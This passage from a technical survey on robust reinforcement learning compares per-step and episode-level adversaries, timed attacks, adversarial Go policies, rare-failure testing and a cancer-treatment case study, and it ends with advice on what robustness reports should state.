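The best results also depend on how the system picks scenarios. A second network predicts the probability $p$ that the current policy will succeed in each scenario, and the system samples in proportion to $1-p$. This rule would give an impossible scenario the greatest weight, whereas the learnability score $p(1-p)$ from the previous section would give it none. The rule therefore works only if something else removes impossible scenarios first. The restricted generator does this, but its own row in the table does not capture that contribution.

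### Where the task breaks

The obvious objection to all these limits is that they prevent the adversary from showing where the task breaks. An agent's return against attacks that must leave 60 per cent of the gap is weak evidence of how it would do against stronger ones. Discarding unsolvable driving scenarios has a similar drawback. A collision may be unavoidable once another car has cut in, but easy to avoid a few seconds earlier by leaving more space. A designer could use scenarios that start too late for any escape to learn which situations the car should stay out of, even if they are useless for teaching it to steer.

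One reply is that training and testing can use different adversaries, since attacks too strong to learn from can still be informative as tests. Schott and colleagues do this by testing their agents at fixed magnitudes with no limit on the damage, and Nguyen and colleagues do it by testing in rougher seas than in training.

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, go further and test a drone against a kind of attack it did not meet in training. They train the drone to reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles, strengthening the disturbances to its observations in stages. At each stage they keep the distribution of the critic's prediction errors close to the previous stage's, so that the drone does not forget what it has learned. They then test it with false satellite-positioning signals.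 When the false signal was of a fixed kind, the drone completed about 99 to 100 per cent of its missions, compared with 20 to 24 per cent for the best earlier robust method. A drone with no robust training did better than that earlier method, though much worse than the new one. Robust training against one kind of attack can thus help against another, but it can also leave an agent worse off than no robust training.

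Separate tests answer only part of the objection, because the training adversary also determines which policy the designer gets. With $\alpha=0.6$, the courier robot learns to go outdoors. In a test against an unrestricted per-step adversary, it would then arrive home with an empty battery. That failure is no reason to change the policy if the wind at the site is always steady. But if the wind can turn between the two legs, the designer may want to retrain with $\alpha$ below 0.5 so that the robot takes the passage.

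## What each kind of robustness test fails to detect

An unrestricted per-step adversary can empty the courier robot's battery on the outdoor route, but no steady wind can. For a given policy $\pi$ and a given set $\Omega$ of parameter values, the two worst cases always come in this order:

$$\inf_{(\omega_0,\omega_1,\ldots)}R\bigl(\pi,(\omega_0,\omega_1,\ldots)\bigr)\ \le\ \inf_{\omega\in\Omega}R(\pi,\omega)$$

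A per-step adversary may pick a new value from $\Omega$ at every step, while an episode-level adversary picks one value and keeps it for the whole episode. The per-step adversary can do at least as much harm, because it may also pick the same value every time. A policy that passes an exact per-step test therefore also passes at every fixed value in $\Omega$, which makes an episode-level test over the same set redundant.

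In practice, robustness tests are inexact because the tester has to use the most harmful adversary that a search has found, which may not be the most harmful one possible. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies for timing a cancer drug against an adversary that can change the simulated tumour's behaviour every month. The paper notes that a trained adversary gives only an upper estimate of the worst-case return.

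In one example from their results, a simple clinical rule delays the cancer's progression by an average of 19.04 months when the monthly changes are random, and by 19.13 months when the adversary controls a tenth of them. The adversary could also have chosen its changes at random, so the true worst case is at most 19.04 months. The difference is small enough to be sampling noise, but a larger difference in this direction would have shown that the search for the worst case had failed.

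Testers can use the ordering for a similar check that takes little compute. They can find the worst fixed value first and start the per-step search from there. If the search ends with a higher return than that fixed value gives, it has missed a more harmful perturbation.

### Why per-step tests miss failures

The ordering holds only if both adversaries choose from the same set, which they often don't. Testers tend to allow a per-step adversary only small disturbances, because large ones end every episode early, while an episode-level test may vary mass or friction widely. The path-following robot that can steer 3 centimetres sideways per step withstands any sequence of gusts that push it 2 centimetres each, but a steady wind that pushes it 4 centimetres per step drives it off the path.

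Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, found a similar gap in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where one policy controls two cooks who make onion soup. Before each game, an attacker may make up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. They trained one agent with RADIAL, which protects against small observation errors, here at most 1/255. An onion on a counter presumably changes the agent's inputs much more. The attack cut this agent's score from 274 to 103 in one of the simpler kitchens and from 304 to 25 in another.

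Limiting how fast an adversary can change the environment can also make a test miss failures. The slow adversary used by Zouitine and colleagues did not find the worst fixed setting for the simulated ant, probably because of where the adversary started.

An adversary's failure to find the most damaging disturbances is harder to notice. Xie and colleagues trained the same kind of policy three times, and the three versions last within 0.1 months of each other in the undisturbed simulator. Against an adversary that controls every month, they last 14.87, 15.97 and 21.53 months. The third version may be more robust, or its adversary may have learned less. The second explanation is plausible because the third version does worst of the three when the adversary controls only a quarter of the months. Training several adversaries against the same policy and reporting the lowest result would help distinguish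 the two explanations.

A per-step adversary can also leave later faults undetected by ending the episode early. On the windy bridge, the harshest adversary topples the agent on the first cell, which leaves the other nine untested. Or suppose a walking robot has a fault that makes it fall when it turns, and the route's first turn comes at step 600. An adversary that can trip the robot at step 10 will do so every time, so the test never reaches the turn. A test with a fixed heavy load that lets the robot walk that far would find the fault. The per-step test still gives the correct worst-case return, but a designer who repairs only the faults it reveals will discover them one at a time. Starting some test episodes from later states avoids this.

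If the adversary is strong enough to make every policy fail, the test can't rank them. Two of the methods that Wu and colleagues tested on the cart-pole task scored zero, so that result gives no reason to prefer either. Testing at several strengths makes this less likely. Xie and colleagues let the adversary control 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the months, and found that the best policy depends on the percentage.

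A test's scoring method can also hide differences between policies. Xie and colleagues normally record progression when the tumour exceeds its original size by 20 per cent, but they also tried counting only growth during treatment. With that change, the time to progression under a rule that withholds the drug whenever the protocol allows is 53.79 months, exactly the same as under the trained policies, because growth during breaks no longer counts.

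### A failure that appears at no fixed setting

Some failures occur only when the disturbance changes during an episode. Suppose a robot arm carries a weight that swings back and forth on a spring about a central position. The spring's stiffness $k$ is uncertain and may take either of two values, one 1.21 times the other.

If the weight has mass $m$ and passes the centre at speed $v$, it travels out to a distance of $v\sqrt{m/k}$ before it turns back. From a distance $x$, it returns to the centre at speed $x\sqrt{k/m}$. With a fixed stiffness, the two square roots cancel and the speed doesn't change. But if the spring is soft on the way out and stiff on the way back, the weight returns at

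$$v\sqrt{\frac{k_{\text{stiff}}}{k_{\text{soft}}}}=v\sqrt{1.21}=1.1\,v$$

Suppose friction removes 3 per cent of the speed on each half-swing (a trip from the centre outwards and back). The speed is then multiplied by 0.97 per half-swing with a fixed spring, and by $1.1\times0.97=1.067$ with a well-timed switch.

| Stiffness | Speed after 20 half-swings, as a multiple of the starting speed |
|---|---|
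| Fixed at either value | 0.54 |
| Stiff on the way out, soft on the way back | 0.08 |
| Chosen at random for each outward and each inward movement | 0.57 on average |
| Soft on the way out, stiff on the way back | 3.7 |

An episode-level test would show the swing dying away at both values and at every value between them. Random switching would rarely expose the problem either. The weight would end up moving faster than it started in only about 2 per cent of runs, and the full 3.7 would occur about once in a trillion runs. But an adversary that sees which way the weight is moving can cause it every time.

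The harmful pattern is a rule that depends only on the current state, so by Iyengar's lemma it is also a fixed environment in the rectangular hull. Such an environment can exist without any adversary, for example when a motor supplies the spring force and responds slightly late. The motor then pulls too weakly while the weight moves out and too strongly while the weight moves back. Testing many fixed stiffnesses would not reveal this, but testing different motor delays would.

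A per-step test must also let the stiffness vary enough. Switching overcomes the friction only if the stiffer value is more than 6 per cent above the softer one ($1/0.97^2\approx1.063$). Within a smaller range, even a perfect per-step adversary will find no failure.

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) compares early and late disturbances more directly. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a peg into a hole and to put a lid on a box. They then moved the peg or lid by up to 5 centimetres along each axis, either at the start of the episode or partway through it (step 20 for the lid, step 50 for the peg). They call their agent robust to the early shift and "somewhat robust" to the later one.

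The size of the shift is the same in both tests, so timing probably explains the difference. A shift at the start just gives the arm a different starting position, while a later one can undo a grip or spoil a movement under way. But this is a mild test, because the shifts are random and come at the same step in every episode, whereas an adversary could wait until the peg was about to enter the hole.

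### Attacks at chosen moments

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2017) studies the timing of attacks as a separate question. Its strategically timed attack alters what the agent sees only when the agent strongly prefers one action, on the assumption that a wrong action does the most harm then. On five Atari games, this attack reduced the agents' scores as much as an attack at every step, while intervening a quarter as often. A second method, the enchanting attack, plans a series of false observations to lead the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reviews such attacks and concludes that their timing matters as much as their magnitude.

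Random disturbances are a poor substitute for adversarial ones. Suppose a robot's 1,000-step trip includes a 10-step crossing where a single push will make it fall. Ten pushes at random steps will hit the crossing on only about 10 per cent of trips. An adversary that can see the robot's position can make it fall on every trip with one push.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a newer method that chooses when to attack a team of agents by predicting the damage. Each series begins with an attack at one step and continues with follow-up attacks over the next few. For each of the next 20 steps, a neural network estimates how much a series starting there would lower the team's expected return. The method then picks the starting step at random, giving steps with larger predicted losses a higher probability.

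A temperature setting controls how strongly the attacker favours more damaging steps. If two steps have predicted losses of 1 and 3, a softmax picks the more damaging one 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 55 per cent at a temperature of 10. Some randomness is useful in training because it keeps the team from learning to expect attacks only at the predicted worst moment. A low temperature makes more sense for a worst-case test.

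Disturbances can also build on one another. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in earlier attacks guided by future rewards, each disturbance depends little on the ones before it. Their attack strengthens this dependence by generating disturbances with a transformer, a network designed for sequences. They report that it matches or surpasses the main existing attacks on Atari games, simulated robots and a football game. An agent that withstood the older attacks may therefore still fail against this one, even if each disturbance is limited to the same size.

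### Failures that ordinary opponents don't find

In the board game Go, the opponent is a per-step adversary that sees the whole board and answers every move. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mostly by playing against itself, so it faced such an opponent throughout its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

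The opponent won without playing Go well. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo failed to detect the threat. Self-play had not exposed this weakness, probably because strong players rarely create such positions.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the ring attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary, and most of the new adversaries won with variants of the ring. Success against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and testers have to train a new adversary against each repaired agent.

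Random episode-level tests can miss serious failures because they are rare. If $n$ independent test episodes contain no failure, a tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. It takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure to show, at that confidence, that the rate is below one in 100,000.

Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, looked for a faster way to find rare failures in a simulated humanoid and in simulated driving. A well-trained agent provides very few failures to learn from, so they trained a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. The predictor selects starting conditions that look dangerous, and the tester corrects for this selection to get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The paper reports finding failures in minutes or hours instead of days.

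Suppose one start in 100,000 leads to a failure, and the predictor places all the dangerous starts in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the total. Within the group, one start in 1,000 fails, so the tester needs about a hundredth as many episodes. The estimated failure rate for all starts is $0.01\times0.001$, or one in 100,000. If the final agent also fails in ways that the weaker versions did not, the predictor may give a low score to the starts that cause those failures, so the tester still has to sample some starts from outside the group.

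The kitchen experiment shows how much more harmful searched changes can be than random ones. Wang and Liu collected recorded games, estimated how much each possible change to the kitchen would disturb the agent's usual choices, and combined the changes with the largest estimated effects. They tested six agents in six kitchens, and the searched changes lowered the score more than random ones in 35 of the 36 cases. One standard agent, for example, scored 550 in an undisturbed kitchen, 24 after random changes and 5 after searched ones. In the remaining case, the RADIAL agent scored 48 after random changes and 51 after searched ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The searched scores are averages over several disturbed kitchens, so the score in the worst kitchen must be at least as low.

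### States missing from nominal data

The failures in Go and in the kitchen probably both happen because a disturbance brings the agent into situations it rarely or never met in training. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this the curse of support shift. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce, and a disturbed environment may produce states that the nominal one cannot.

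There is a proof that an agent may be unable to learn robust behaviour from the nominal environment, however long it trains there. The example used has a good state and a bad state, which can be illustrated by a robot that is either upright or fallen. The robot earns 1 for each of three steps on which it is upright. In the nominal environment, it starts upright and never falls. If it fell, rolling to one side would get it up with probability 0.9, and rolling to the other with probability 0.1. Nothing that happens while it is upright indicates which side is better.

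Let the adversary shift up to 0.1 of the probability at each step. It makes the upright robot fall with probability 0.1 and lowers the chance of getting up by the same amount. If the robot knows the right way to roll, its worst-case return is

$$1+0.9\times1.9+0.1\times0.8=2.79$$

If the robot rolls the wrong way, the last term is zero and the return is 2.71. In the nominal environment, both policies earn exactly 3. Running more episodes there would not help the robot choose between the policies, because it never falls in that environment.

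Lu and colleagues show that every learning algorithm has this problem in at least one of the two possible versions of the task. In that version, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of training episodes, so the agent does not improve with practice. The problem also matters when the states are reachable but rare. A robot that fell once in a million nominal episodes would need many millions of episodes to learn how to get up.

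The difficulty comes from how the agent collects data. If the designer has a simulator that can start from any state, the robot can begin some episodes lying down and learn which way to roll. Recordings that cover the fallen state would also work.

Without either, Lu and colleagues need a further assumption, that the worst state has zero value even under the best policy. For example, a fallen robot that can never get up earns no reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn there. They give an algorithm for this case and prove that it needs fewer samples as the adversary's radius $\rho$ grows. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples is proportional to the smaller of the episode length $H$ and $1/\rho$, multiplied by $H^2$ and by the numbers of states and actions. With 100-step episodes and $\rho=0.1$, the agent needs roughly a tenth as many samples as in the same task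 without an adversary, because a strong adversary can soon ruin the agent's prospects from any state, which makes small differences between states matter less.

Wang and Liu's random attacks fit this explanation, because they did more damage when the researchers excluded changes that had often appeared in recorded games. Training from varied starting kitchens helped. In the kitchen where the standard agent scored 5 under the searched attack, an agent trained this way scored 114, and one trained with Wang and Liu's own method scored 248. Their method first teaches the agent to act in a disturbed kitchen roughly as it would in a normal one, so that it earns some reward, and then starts reinforcement learning.

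Under support shift, the agent reaches states it doesn't visit in nominal runs, so nominal performance doesn't show whether it can recover from them. An episode-level test can measure recovery only if some fixed disturbance leads to those states. A per-step adversary can often force the agent into them, but if the robot then falls and the episode ends, the test still doesn't measure recovery.

### Testing against disturbances not used in training

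An agent that scores well against the kind of disturbance it trained on may not score well against another, so each policy needs testing against several kinds. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) do part of this in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They take an agent that has already learned a model of its environment and make it more cautious without further training. Before each action, the agent uses the model to simulate several possible futures. After each simulated step, an adversary shifts the predicted state, within a fixed radius, towards one the agent rates as worse.

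Herremans and colleagues used a per-step adversary in planning, but all their tests used fixed changes. They changed the torso mass and ground friction for a simulated hopper, and the damping and gear ratio for a robot arm. They trained five agents and averaged 20 episodes for each. In every case, return fell less than for the same agent without the pessimistic planning. On the arm, planning without an adversary accounted for a good part of the gain.

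The results suggest that protection against a per-step adversary can carry over to fixed changes. They don't show how well the agent handles disturbances that change during an episode, which are what it plans for. On the hopper, return was highest for radii between about 0.045 and 0.075 and fell at 0.12, so more pessimism was not always better.

The imagined adversary is also weaker than a true worst case, because it minimises the value the agent learned in the nominal environment. Suppose it can push the hopper into one of two states. The first is worth 5 in the nominal environment but 1 if the disturbances continue, and the second is worth 4 in the nominal environment but 3 if they continue. The adversary picks the second, although the first is worse for a robot that will be pushed again. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found that the planner must end an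 imagined rollout once the predictions of several learned models diverge. Without this rule, the agent did worse on the arm than with no planning, since the adversary had pushed the rollouts into states the models could not predict reliably.

Xie and colleagues' cancer study is a fuller example of cross-evaluation. A doctor decides each month whether to give a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Pausing the drug lets drug-sensitive cells recover and compete with resistant ones, which keeps the drug working for longer. The doctor cannot count the two kinds of cell, so relies on PSA, a blood marker of the tumour's size. The simulator uses data from 32 patients.

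Two simple rules serve as baselines. One gives the drug continuously, and the other, AT50, pauses it when PSA falls below half its original level and resumes it when PSA returns to that original level. Of the three learned policies, the first was trained in the undisturbed simulator, the second with random errors of up to about 20 per cent in the PSA readings, and the third against an adversary that controls the tumour's growth and competition in a quarter of the months, with random changes in the rest. The table gives the average number of months before the cancer progresses in 1,000 simulated patients.

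| Policy | No disturbance | Random monthly changes | Adversary controls 25% of months | Adversary controls every month | PSA errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 | 15.8 |
| AT50 | 29.6 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 11.7 | 16.5 |
| Trained without disturbance | **50.4** | 45.7 | 39.1 | 17.5 | 33.0 |
| Trained with PSA errors | 45.9 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 18.8 | **44.5** |
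| Trained against the monthly adversary | 48.8 | **53.3** | **46.6** | **23.3** | 38.7 |

Each learned policy outperforms the others under the conditions it trained for. The policy trained without disturbances would score highest in a test without them, but its gain over continuous treatment falls by about half when PSA readings are inaccurate. The policy trained with PSA errors would score highest in a test with only those errors, but it does 5.7 months worse than the best policy when the adversary controls a quarter of the months.

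The policy trained against the monthly adversary comes closest to a good all-round choice. It loses 1.6 months with no disturbance and gains 5.7 months under PSA errors, which were absent from its training. Xie and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a default, with PSA errors added where they are a concern. Their comparison doesn't include a policy trained on both, so it doesn't show whether combining them would worsen results.

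Averages can also hide harm to individual patients. With no disturbance, AT50 lasts almost twice as long as continuous treatment on average, but 28 per cent of patients progress more than three months sooner than they would under continuous treatment.

The table lacks one useful test, in which the tumour's parameters differ from the nominal ones but stay fixed throughout treatment. The study comes close with a second set of policies, trained on a broad population whose parameters vary between patients but stay fixed for each one. On the 32 real patients' data, the policy with no further robust training lasts 48.6 months without disturbance but only 13.6 when the adversary controls every month. A policy also trained against a monthly adversary lasts 45.8 months without disturbance and 21.2 when the adversary controls every month.

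The adversary can pick the same harmful parameters every month, so the first policy's losses do not show that training on fixed parameters left it unprepared for change. The weakest competition the adversary can choose may cause most of the loss. Each monthly choice comes from 32 combinations of parameters, so the tester could run every policy with each combination held fixed. Each policy's lowest result would be its episode-level worst case, and any further drop under a well-optimised monthly adversary would measure the effect of changing the parameters over time.

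### What a robustness report should state

A robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing five things about the adversary: what it may change, by how much, when, what information it has, and how thoroughly the tester searched for its best choices. The tests described above differ in all five.

| Test | What changes | Limit | When | What the adversary knows | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
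| Xie and colleagues | Tumour growth and competition | 32 combinations, with a set share of months under its control | Every month | PSA, past treatment and its own last choice, but not this month's treatment | A new adversary for each policy, with 2,000 training updates |
| Wang and Liu | Objects in the kitchen | Three changes | Before the game | The policy's network and recorded games | Changes with the largest estimated effects |
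| Liu and colleagues | Position of a peg or lid | 5 cm along each axis | At the start or at a set later step | Nothing | Random shifts |
| Herremans and colleagues | Mass, friction, damping or gear ratio | A chosen range of values | Before the episode | Nothing | Chosen values |

The uncertainty set and its radius determine which failures a test can detect. For the weight on the spring, a report should give the range of stiffness, since a range of 5 per cent and one of 21 per cent lead to opposite conclusions. It should also state whether the test varies parameters together or one at a time, because a test that changes mass and friction one at a time may miss a failure that occurs only when both are high.

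The label "static" or "dynamic" doesn't fully describe a perturbation's timing. A report should also state how often the adversary may act, how far it may move each time, and where it starts. If the number of disturbances is limited, the report should state whether the adversary chooses when they occur or the tester draws the times at random.

The adversary's information can matter as much as its strength. In the courier example, resetting the wind on every trip did extra harm only if the adversary knew which side the robot had taken. The agent's own information also belongs in the report, because a policy that receives the disturbed parameters as input has an easier task than one that must infer them.

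Search effort is the detail most likely to be missing from a report and the hardest to judge. A report should state how many adversaries were trained, for how long, and the lowest and average returns under them. It should also give the return under the worst fixed value and under random disturbances from the same set. If the trained adversary does less damage than either of these, its result is not a credible estimate of the worst case. If training used a limited adversary, such as a reward-preserving one, the report should also include a separate test without that limit.
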